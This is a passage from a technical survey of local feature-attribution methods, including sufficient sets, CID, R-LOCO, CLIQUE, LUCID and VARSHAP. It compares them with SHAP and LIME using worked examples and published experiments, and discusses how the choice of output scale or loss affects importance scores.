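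In one of those datasets, on employees leaving their jobs, the anchors had 0.82 conditions on average, so some must have been empty. For those employees, the model's usual prediction was common enough to pass the precision test without any conditions.

Exact answers can require a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues report that computing a same-decision probability is NP-hard even for a naive Bayes model. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the smallest set of features that keeps a tree's decision with a required probability. Sampling gives approximate answers, and *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up Anchors by reusing earlier rules.

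### Redundant features

As with contextual importance, redundant features can all score zero. If the lender approves at 0.6, it rejects only (0,0), so at (1,1) each feature has a causal necessity of 0, although changing both would cause a rejection.

Watson and colleagues avoid this by scoring sets of features as well as single ones. The pair has a causal necessity of 1. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) likewise found that necessity rose when several top-ranked features could change together. As with Shapley values, the drawback is the number of sets to check.

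Fixing features has the opposite problem, because it gives too many answers. At the 0.6 threshold, x1 = 1 guarantees approval and so does x2 = 1. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls a minimal set that guarantees a decision a sufficient reason, and notes that one decision can have very many. Requiring a high probability instead of certainty allows smaller sets, which motivates *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025), but it doesn't make the answer unique.

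Amoukou and Brunel define a feature's local explanatory importance as the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it, where "sufficient" usually means a same-decision probability of at least 0.9. At (1,1), x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0 when the lender's threshold is 0.75, and each scores 0.5 when the threshold is 0.6. Amoukou and Brunel recommend the measure partly because, unlike SHAP and LIME values, it does not depend on the range of the predictions.

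A feature's score depends on the required probability. For one simulated lung-cancer patient, five sets of features were sufficient, and coughing appeared in four of them, so its score was 0.8. Three of the five sets had probabilities between 0.900 and 0.908. Raising the requirement to 0.91 would remove those three, and larger sets might replace them.

In a test on simulated data, the outcome was X1 + X2 when X5 was at most zero and X3 + X4 otherwise, and another 95 features were irrelevant. Sufficient sets included 99 per cent of the features in use for each record, and 2 per cent of the features they selected were wrong. The top three SHAP features included 73 per cent, with 27 per cent wrong, and LIME's selections included 50 per cent, with 49 per cent wrong. For records with X5 above zero, SHAP ranked X1 and X2 above the features in use. These results count against reading SHAP values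 as a list of the inputs a model used for one record. However, SHAP values measure something different, because they compare the record with others for which X1 and X2 did matter.

### Regression needs a tolerance

A predicted price has no yes or no, and redrawing any relevant feature usually changes it a little. Amoukou and Brunel therefore count an outcome as unchanged if it stays close to the original y:

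SDP(S) = P((Y − y)² ≤ t | the features in S keep the instance's values)

The earlier linear model predicts a price of 375,000 dollars for a house with 130 square metres and one bathroom. Suppose other houses have one, two or three bathrooms equally often, whatever their size. Fixing the floor area and redrawing the number of bathrooms then gives predictions of 375,000, 390,000 or 405,000 dollars. The same-decision probability is one third with a tolerance of 10,000 dollars, two thirds with 20,000 and 1 with 30,000.

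A tolerance in dollars also makes the measure depend on the output scale, because equal dollar distances above and below a price are unequal in log price. Amoukou and Brunel call t the hardest setting to choose, and suggest replacing it with a range between two percentiles of the outcomes expected for that record. Any increasing transformation of the output changes the percentiles in the same way, so this restores order-invariance apart from estimation error. The percentile range works less well for explaining a deterministic model, because its output for a complete record has no spread. Watson and colleagues would instead choose a cut-off that matters to the user, such as a buyer's budget.

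### Counterfactual importance distributions

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, compare the values a feature takes when the decision changes with the values it takes when the decision holds. CID, short for Counterfactual Importance Distribution, explains one prediction in three steps:

1. Use the software library DiCE to generate 50 altered versions of the record that change the decision and 50 that do not.
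2. For each feature, estimate a smooth density curve of its values in each group.
3. Score the feature as d = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves at each point) / (area under the higher).

The score is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Two curves that share 95 per cent of their area have a score of 1 − 0.95 / 1.05 = 0.095. The score is order-invariant when DiCE generates the records by random sampling, because only the decision separates the groups. A generator that uses the predicted probability to guide its search might produce different records after a transformation.

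CID scores one feature at a time, so it can miss interactions. If a model outputs yes only when two binary features differ, each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups, and both features score zero. The published version handles only numerical features, because density curves suit categories poorly.

Conti and colleagues tested CID on a logistic regression for diabetes and a random forest for heart disease. On the diabetes data, SHAP and LIME shared 84 per cent of their top four features, while CID shared 57 per cent with SHAP and 53 per cent with LIME. The standard diabetes dataset has eight features, so two sets of four chosen at random would share half their features on average. On the heart data, CID shared about a third with each method.

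They also computed the deletion scores described earlier, comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), from the predicted probabilities, replacing deleted features with their averages. "DiCE" here means that library's own importance scores:

| Method | Diabetes: comprehensiveness | Diabetes: sufficiency | Heart: comprehensiveness | Heart: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
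| CID | 0.54 ± 0.26 | −0.13 ± 0.14 | 1.80 ± 0.10 | 2.21 ± 0.14 |
| LIME | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.82 ± 0.08 | 2.27 ± 0.13 |
| SHAP | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 2.70 ± 0.13 |
| DiCE | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 2.72 ± 0.12 |

CID did best on the diabetes data and about as well as LIME on the heart data. But the heart figures include values above 1, which the stated formula cannot produce because it averages differences between probabilities. If the figures are sums instead of averages, the methods would still rank in the same order.

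The diabetes result also depends on the smoothing. With two other standard shapes for the density curves, comprehensiveness fell from 0.54 to 0.16, close to the figures for SHAP and LIME. Only about a quarter of the top four features matched the original ones, fewer than would be expected by chance. CID scores don't depend on the model's output scale, but a routine choice of smoothing can change which features rank highest.

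### Checking SHAP and LIME rankings against necessity and sufficiency

Necessity and sufficiency can also be used to test other explanations. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) did this in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* with four models that predict whether a drilling site contains oil or gas: a logistic regression, a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a weighted vote of the three. The data had 35 attributes, and the models' accuracy on 101 test cases was between 71 and 75 per cent.

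They measured necessity by changing one feature of a record and counting how often the decision changed. They measured sufficiency by copying a feature's value from a record with one decision into records with the other and counting how often the decision switched. They then grouped features by the rank LIME or SHAP gave them in each test case (first, second, third or lower) and averaged the features' overall necessity and sufficiency scores at each rank. They hypothesized that both averages would fall from each rank to the next.

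For necessity, the hypothesis failed for the naive Bayes model and the weighted vote, because both LIME and SHAP ranked features second that were more necessary than those they ranked first. The two failures are closely related, since naive Bayes has five of the seven votes. Both methods' rankings were consistent with the hypothesis for the random forest, and SHAP's were also consistent for the logistic regression. For sufficiency, Chowdhury and colleagues judged SHAP's rankings consistent with the hypothesis in all four models.

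The test uses each feature's average score over many records, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a particular site was right. A ranking can also fail the test and still be correct. In the running example with a threshold of 0.6, both features have a causal necessity of zero at (1,1), yet SHAP correctly assigns x1 twice as large a contribution to the log-odds as x2.

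## Does measuring lost accuracy instead of output change help?

Other measures score a feature by how much worse the predictions become without it, or by how much of the output's variation it accounts for. Much of the argument for them is that SHAP and LIME can wrongly give a nonzero attribution to a feature that has no effect on the prediction being explained.

### Attributions to features the model ignores

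Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, illustrate the flaw with a model that switches between two formulas:

output = x1 + x2 if x6 ≤ 0, and x3 + x4 if x6 > 0

In their simulated data, the six features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. For a record with x6 below zero, changing x3 does nothing, but x3 still gets a SHAP value. In half the orders in which features become known, x6 comes before x3, so adding x3 changes nothing. In the other half, x6 is still unknown, so there is a 50 per cent chance that the formula with x3 applies, and adding x3 changes the average output by half its value. The attribution of x3 is therefore a quarter of its value. By the same reasoning, x1 gets three quarters of its value.

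Here are the exact SHAP values for two records that differ only in x3:

| Feature | Record A: value | Record A: SHAP | Record B: value | Record B: SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| x3 | 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.8 | −0.20 |
| x4 | −0.4 | −0.10 | −0.4 | −0.10 |
| x6 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

Both predictions are 0.6. In record A, x3 has a larger attribution than x1, although only x1 affects the prediction. Someone comparing the two records would wrongly conclude that x3 helped one and hurt the other. A pairwise comparison of A with B would assign every feature zero.

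Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version for models that are linear within each of several rectangular regions, with independent features. Each SHAP value is a sum with one term for every region, including regions that don't contain the record. If the coefficient of x3 in the second formula were ten times larger, x3's attribution in record A would rise from 0.20 to 2.0, but predictions for records with x6 below zero would not change. Two models can therefore make the same predictions for an entire group of customers and still have different SHAP values for them.

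*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example. Its model has two yes/no features and outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x2 = 1 and −0.5 if x2 = 0. At (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0, while x2's is 0.25. Adding x1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, but adding it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

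These SHAP values are still correct as comparisons with the whole population, but a nonzero value does not prove that the feature affected this prediction. If the features are independent, a feature that the model never uses still gets a value of zero.

### R-LOCO: what a prediction loses without a feature

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, short for Regional Leave Out COvariates:

1. Fit one model with all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
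2. For each record and each feature, compute how far the prediction's score falls when the feature is left out.
3. Group the records whose lists of falls are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Average the falls within each group. These averages are the attributions for every record in the group.
5. Assign a new record to the group whose members have the most similar feature values.

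For a numerical outcome y and a prediction f, the suggested score is

score = 1 − (y − f)² / variance of the outcome

Averaged over all records, this score is R². It is unit-free, because replacing y and f with a·y + b and a·f + b multiplies both the squared error and the variance by a². Suppose house prices have a standard deviation of 100,000 dollars, and the prediction for one house is wrong by 10,000 dollars with floor area and by 60,000 without it. The scores are 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the score falls by 0.35, whether prices are in dollars or thousands of dollars. Without dividing by the variance, the fall would be 3.5 billion in squared dollars or 3,500 in squared thousands. For the fall to be unit-free, the refitted models' predictions must also scale with the outcome, which those of a lasso with a fixed penalty would not do.

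The score is not order-invariant. In the earlier example where a garden adds 20 per cent to a house's price, suppose the full model predicts prices exactly. Leaving out the garden then causes an error of 60,000 dollars for a central house and 20,000 for an outlying one. The first squared error is nine times the second, so accuracy falls by 0.071 for the central house and 0.008 for the outlying one. If the model predicts log price instead, accuracy falls by 0.027 for both houses.

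For yes/no outcomes, Amoukou and Brunel suggest a score of 1 for a correct classification and 0 for a wrong one. Like other decision-based measures, this version is order-invariant but does not reflect the distance from the threshold.

In the switching model, when x6 is below zero, R-LOCO with perfect groups attributes 0.5 each to x1, x2 and x6 and zero to the other features. The three add up to 1.5, so R-LOCO has no counterpart to local accuracy. The attributions also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge that this matters when a model outputs x2 for positive x1 and −x2 for negative x1. The squared falls are the same in both cases, so the clustering cannot separate the two. They suggest adding the signed differences between the two predictions to each record's list.

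### How well R-LOCO found the features in use

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on three simulated models that switch between formulas, over 50 runs. They counted how many of the active formula's features appeared among each method's top features, leaving out the features that control the switch.

| Method | Linear formulas | Squares and roots | Products of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
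| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Leave-one-out averaged over all records | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The gap between the first two rows comes from the clustering. If a group includes records from another region, its attributions are biased in proportion to the share of misplaced records.

The SHAP result for the linear formulas is hard to reconcile with the theorem. A feature's exact SHAP value is three quarters of the feature's value if it is in use and one quarter if it is not, so the top two should be right about 80 per cent of the time. The published figure is 41 per cent, close to what picking two of the five features at random would achieve. If SHAP scored 80 per cent, R-LOCO would still lead, but by much less.

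The simulations also favoured R-LOCO because each outcome was the model's exact output. With real outcomes, the clustering may partly separate lucky predictions from unlucky ones. In a test with XGBoost on two real datasets, setting R-LOCO's top features to zero damaged the predictions more than zeroing SHAP's or LIME's. On one of the datasets, another regional method did slightly better beyond the top three features. This test measures prediction error, as R-LOCO does, so it suits R-LOCO better than it suits SHAP.

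Amoukou and Brunel urge care in extending their results beyond piecewise linear models, partly because a "ground truth explanation" is hard to define. They also say that choosing and refining the regions remains a key challenge.

### CLIQUE: replacing one feature and measuring the error

R-LOCO compares models trained with different features, so it measures how replaceable a feature is. Duplicate columns therefore score zero, as they do for conditional evidence. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) instead studies "model reliance", which is how much a given model depends on a feature for its accuracy.

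CLIQUE, introduced by Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, measures something close to this for each record:

importance = average error after replacing the feature − original error

The method replaces the feature's value with each quantile in a grid, 25 in the experiments, and keeps the other features fixed. The predictions come from cross-validation, so the model that predicts a record was not trained on it. If no replacement changes the prediction, the importance is exactly zero.

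In one simulation, the outcome was 1 if v1 and v2 were both above −1/3 and 0 otherwise, with both features evenly spread between −1 and 1. A perfect model would give these importances for v1:

| v1 | v2 | Outcome | Importance of v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −1/3 | Above −1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Below −1/3 | Above −1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Either | Below −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a third of the replacements fall below −1/3 and make the prediction wrong. In the second row, two thirds of them are above −1/3. In the last row, v1 cannot change the outcome, but its exact SHAP value is still 1/9 when v1 is above −1/3.

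Bladen and colleagues trained a random forest on 400 such records and looked at the cases where v1 could not matter. After they divided each method's values by its largest value, the average distance from zero was 0.009 for CLIQUE, 0.232 for SHAP and 0.411 for LIME. They caution that this tests a single property and does not rank the methods overall. LIME came closer to the right pattern with a much narrower kernel, but users with real data have no known pattern to tune it against.

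When v1 and v2 are both below −1/3, CLIQUE assigns both zero importance, because changing only one of them cannot change the outcome. Contextual importance and causal necessity have the same limitation.

### The units of CLIQUE

When CLIQUE uses absolute error, its values for a regression are in the units of the outcome. Bladen and colleagues applied it to concrete strength in megapascals. By CLIQUE, cement was on average 1.68 times as important in samples up to 75 days old as in older ones, compared with 1.36 times by mean absolute SHAP. Switching to kilopascals would make the importances a thousand times larger but leave these ratios unchanged.

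For classifiers, CLIQUE averages the absolute errors in the class probabilities, so its values have a bound that depends on the number of classes. If the model gives the true class probability p, the errors add up to 2·(1 − p), because the true class is off by 1 − p and the other classes together are off by the same amount. The average is therefore 1 − p with two classes and (1 − p)/5 with ten. A replacement that lowers the true class's probability by 0.5 counts as 0.5 with two classes and 0.1 with ten.

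An advantage of measuring lost accuracy is that each feature gets one value per record, however many classes there are, whereas SHAP and LIME explain each class separately. Bladen and colleagues used CLIQUE on a random forest that classified handwritten digits from 64 pixels. One pixel near the lower middle of the image was most important for the digits 3 and 9. It was blank in more than 80 per cent of the images of those digits and in fewer than 60 per cent of the other images, so a blank there was evidence for a 3 or a 9.

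CLIQUE also requires the actual outcome for the record it explains. In the running example at (1,1), the model predicts the same high risk for a person who defaults and one who repays. The importance of x1 is +0.111 for the first, because the prediction was right, and −0.111 for the second, because it was wrong. CLIQUE can therefore help find features that cause errors, but it cannot explain a decision on a new loan whose outcome is unknown.

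The values still depend on the model's confidence. Dividing the log-odds by 2 lowers the first figure from 0.111 to 0.098. Bladen and colleagues say that poor calibration or an unlucky cross-validation split of a small dataset can distort the results. They also acknowledge that the grid creates unrealistic records.

### Realistic replacements

Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, address the unrealistic records by drawing replacements from the feature's distribution given all the others. In their version for squared error, importance is the average squared change in the prediction, so it needs no outcomes. It splits into two parts:

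importance = variance of the outputs after replacement + (original output − average output after replacement)²

The second part is the squared change from leaving the feature out, if the reduced model is the best possible one. The two parts are equal on average over the population but can differ for a single record. If 90 per cent of the background records in the running example had x1 = 1, the two parts for x1 at (1,1), measured in probability, would be 0.0044 and 0.0005.

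How a method treats correlated features can matter a great deal. Suppose a model outputs x1, which has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with x2. The average importance of x1 is 2 if its replacement values are drawn independently of x2, but 0.38 if they are drawn conditional on x2. In a simulation with correlated features, Wang and colleagues found a mean squared error of 4.460 for CLIQUE and 0.004 for their own method, LUCID. In another with independent features, CLIQUE did better (0.001 against 0.022). The target in both simulations was LUCID's definition of importance, so the first result shows mainly that the methods measure different things when features are correlated.

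Wang and colleagues also found that leaving out a feature and refitting the model can give importance to a feature with no local effect, because the two fitted models differ by chance. R-LOCO averages within groups, which should reduce this noise, but in the switching simulations it still gave unused features 2 to 3 per cent of the total on average.

### VARSHAP: dividing up local variance

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the record's features and measures how much the output varies. Its attributions still come from the Shapley formula, but they divide up the reduction in this variance as the features become known.

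Because the noise is centred on the record, the model's behaviour far from it has little influence. In one experiment, Gajewski and colleagues changed the formula for one group of simulated patients and explained the prediction for a patient in another group, whose formula they left unchanged. The SHAP value of the second feature changed from positive to negative, while the VARSHAP and LIME values stayed about the same.

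Gajewski and colleagues require that adding a constant to the output leave the attributions unchanged, and VARSHAP meets this condition, as SHAP does. Multiplication has a larger effect than in SHAP. If the output f becomes a·f + b, then

variance of (a·f + b) = a² × variance of f

The Shapley formula adds and subtracts these variances with fixed weights, so every attribution is multiplied by a². Changing the output from dollars to cents makes SHAP values 100 times larger and VARSHAP values 10,000 times larger.

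For a linear model with independent noise, the attribution is the squared weight times the variance of the noise. The house-price model has weights of 2,000 dollars per square metre and 15,000 dollars per bathroom. If the noise has standard deviations of 10 square metres and half a bathroom, the attributions are 400 million and 56 million squared dollars. Floor area has 88 per cent of the total, but taking square roots first would reduce its share to 73 per cent. Every house gets the same attributions, because they measure how sensitive the price is to each feature, not how the house differs from the average.

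A share of the variance is unit-free. With very small noise it is also nearly order-invariant, because a smooth conversion over such a short distance is almost a rescaling. The raw values still depend on the output scale, even with noise this small. If a feature has equal attributions in log-odds at two points, its attribution in probability is about 31 times as large where the probability is 0.5 as where it is 0.953. The rescaling argument also fails for tree models, because their outputs change in steps.

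Gajewski and colleagues ranked eight versions of VARSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on twelve tests across three datasets. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, compared with 3.74 for KernelSHAP with sampled data and 5.51 for the best version of LIME. VARSHAP led overall because it did better on most of the tests of stability and simplicity. Of the six tests of faithfulness to the model, KernelSHAP ranked first on three, and LIME ranked first on the three that replaced deleted features with a "black" value. Gajewski and colleagues describe their use of independent noise as a simplification that may miss complex interactions.

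### A choice of loss is a choice of scale

Measuring error gives two models a common reference, the actual outcome, even if one produces log-odds and the other probabilities. But an analyst must still choose an error measure, and this choice affects the results much as the output scale affects SHAP values.

In the running example, suppose the model's probabilities are the true ones, and "leaving out" a feature means averaging the probability over its values. The expected increases in error at (1,1) are:

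| Loss | x1 | x2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.100 | 0.032 | 3.1 |
| Log loss | 0.061 | 0.010 | 6.1 |
| Squared error | 0.0123 | 0.0013 | 9.5 |
| Share of wrong decisions, threshold 0.75 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Share of wrong decisions, threshold 0.90 | 0.905 | 0 | – |

Log loss is the negative log of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which connects it to evidence about that outcome. Depending on the loss used, x1 is about three times as important as x2, nearly ten times as important, or the two are equally unimportant.

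*Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) notes that the average outcome given the features, or a simple function of it, is often the best prediction under squared error, log loss and classification accuracy. Two analysts who choose different losses can therefore use the same ideal model and still disagree about how much a feature contributes to it. *Null importance* (2026) includes the loss in its definition of a feature's predictive relevance, along with the data distribution and the permitted models.

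In a regression simulation by Bladen and colleagues, squared error produced much larger differences in importance than absolute error because large errors dominated. They chose absolute error for its robustness. Amoukou and Brunel say the choice should depend on the context and goals of the analysis.

For a lender, the natural loss is the money that a wrong prediction costs. If a default costs 10,000 dollars and a wrongly rejected applicant costs 500 dollars in lost interest, the lender can express in dollars the cost of leaving out any feature, for any model that produces a decision. That figure would measure the feature's value to the lender, but it would not explain how the model reached a particular applicant's score.
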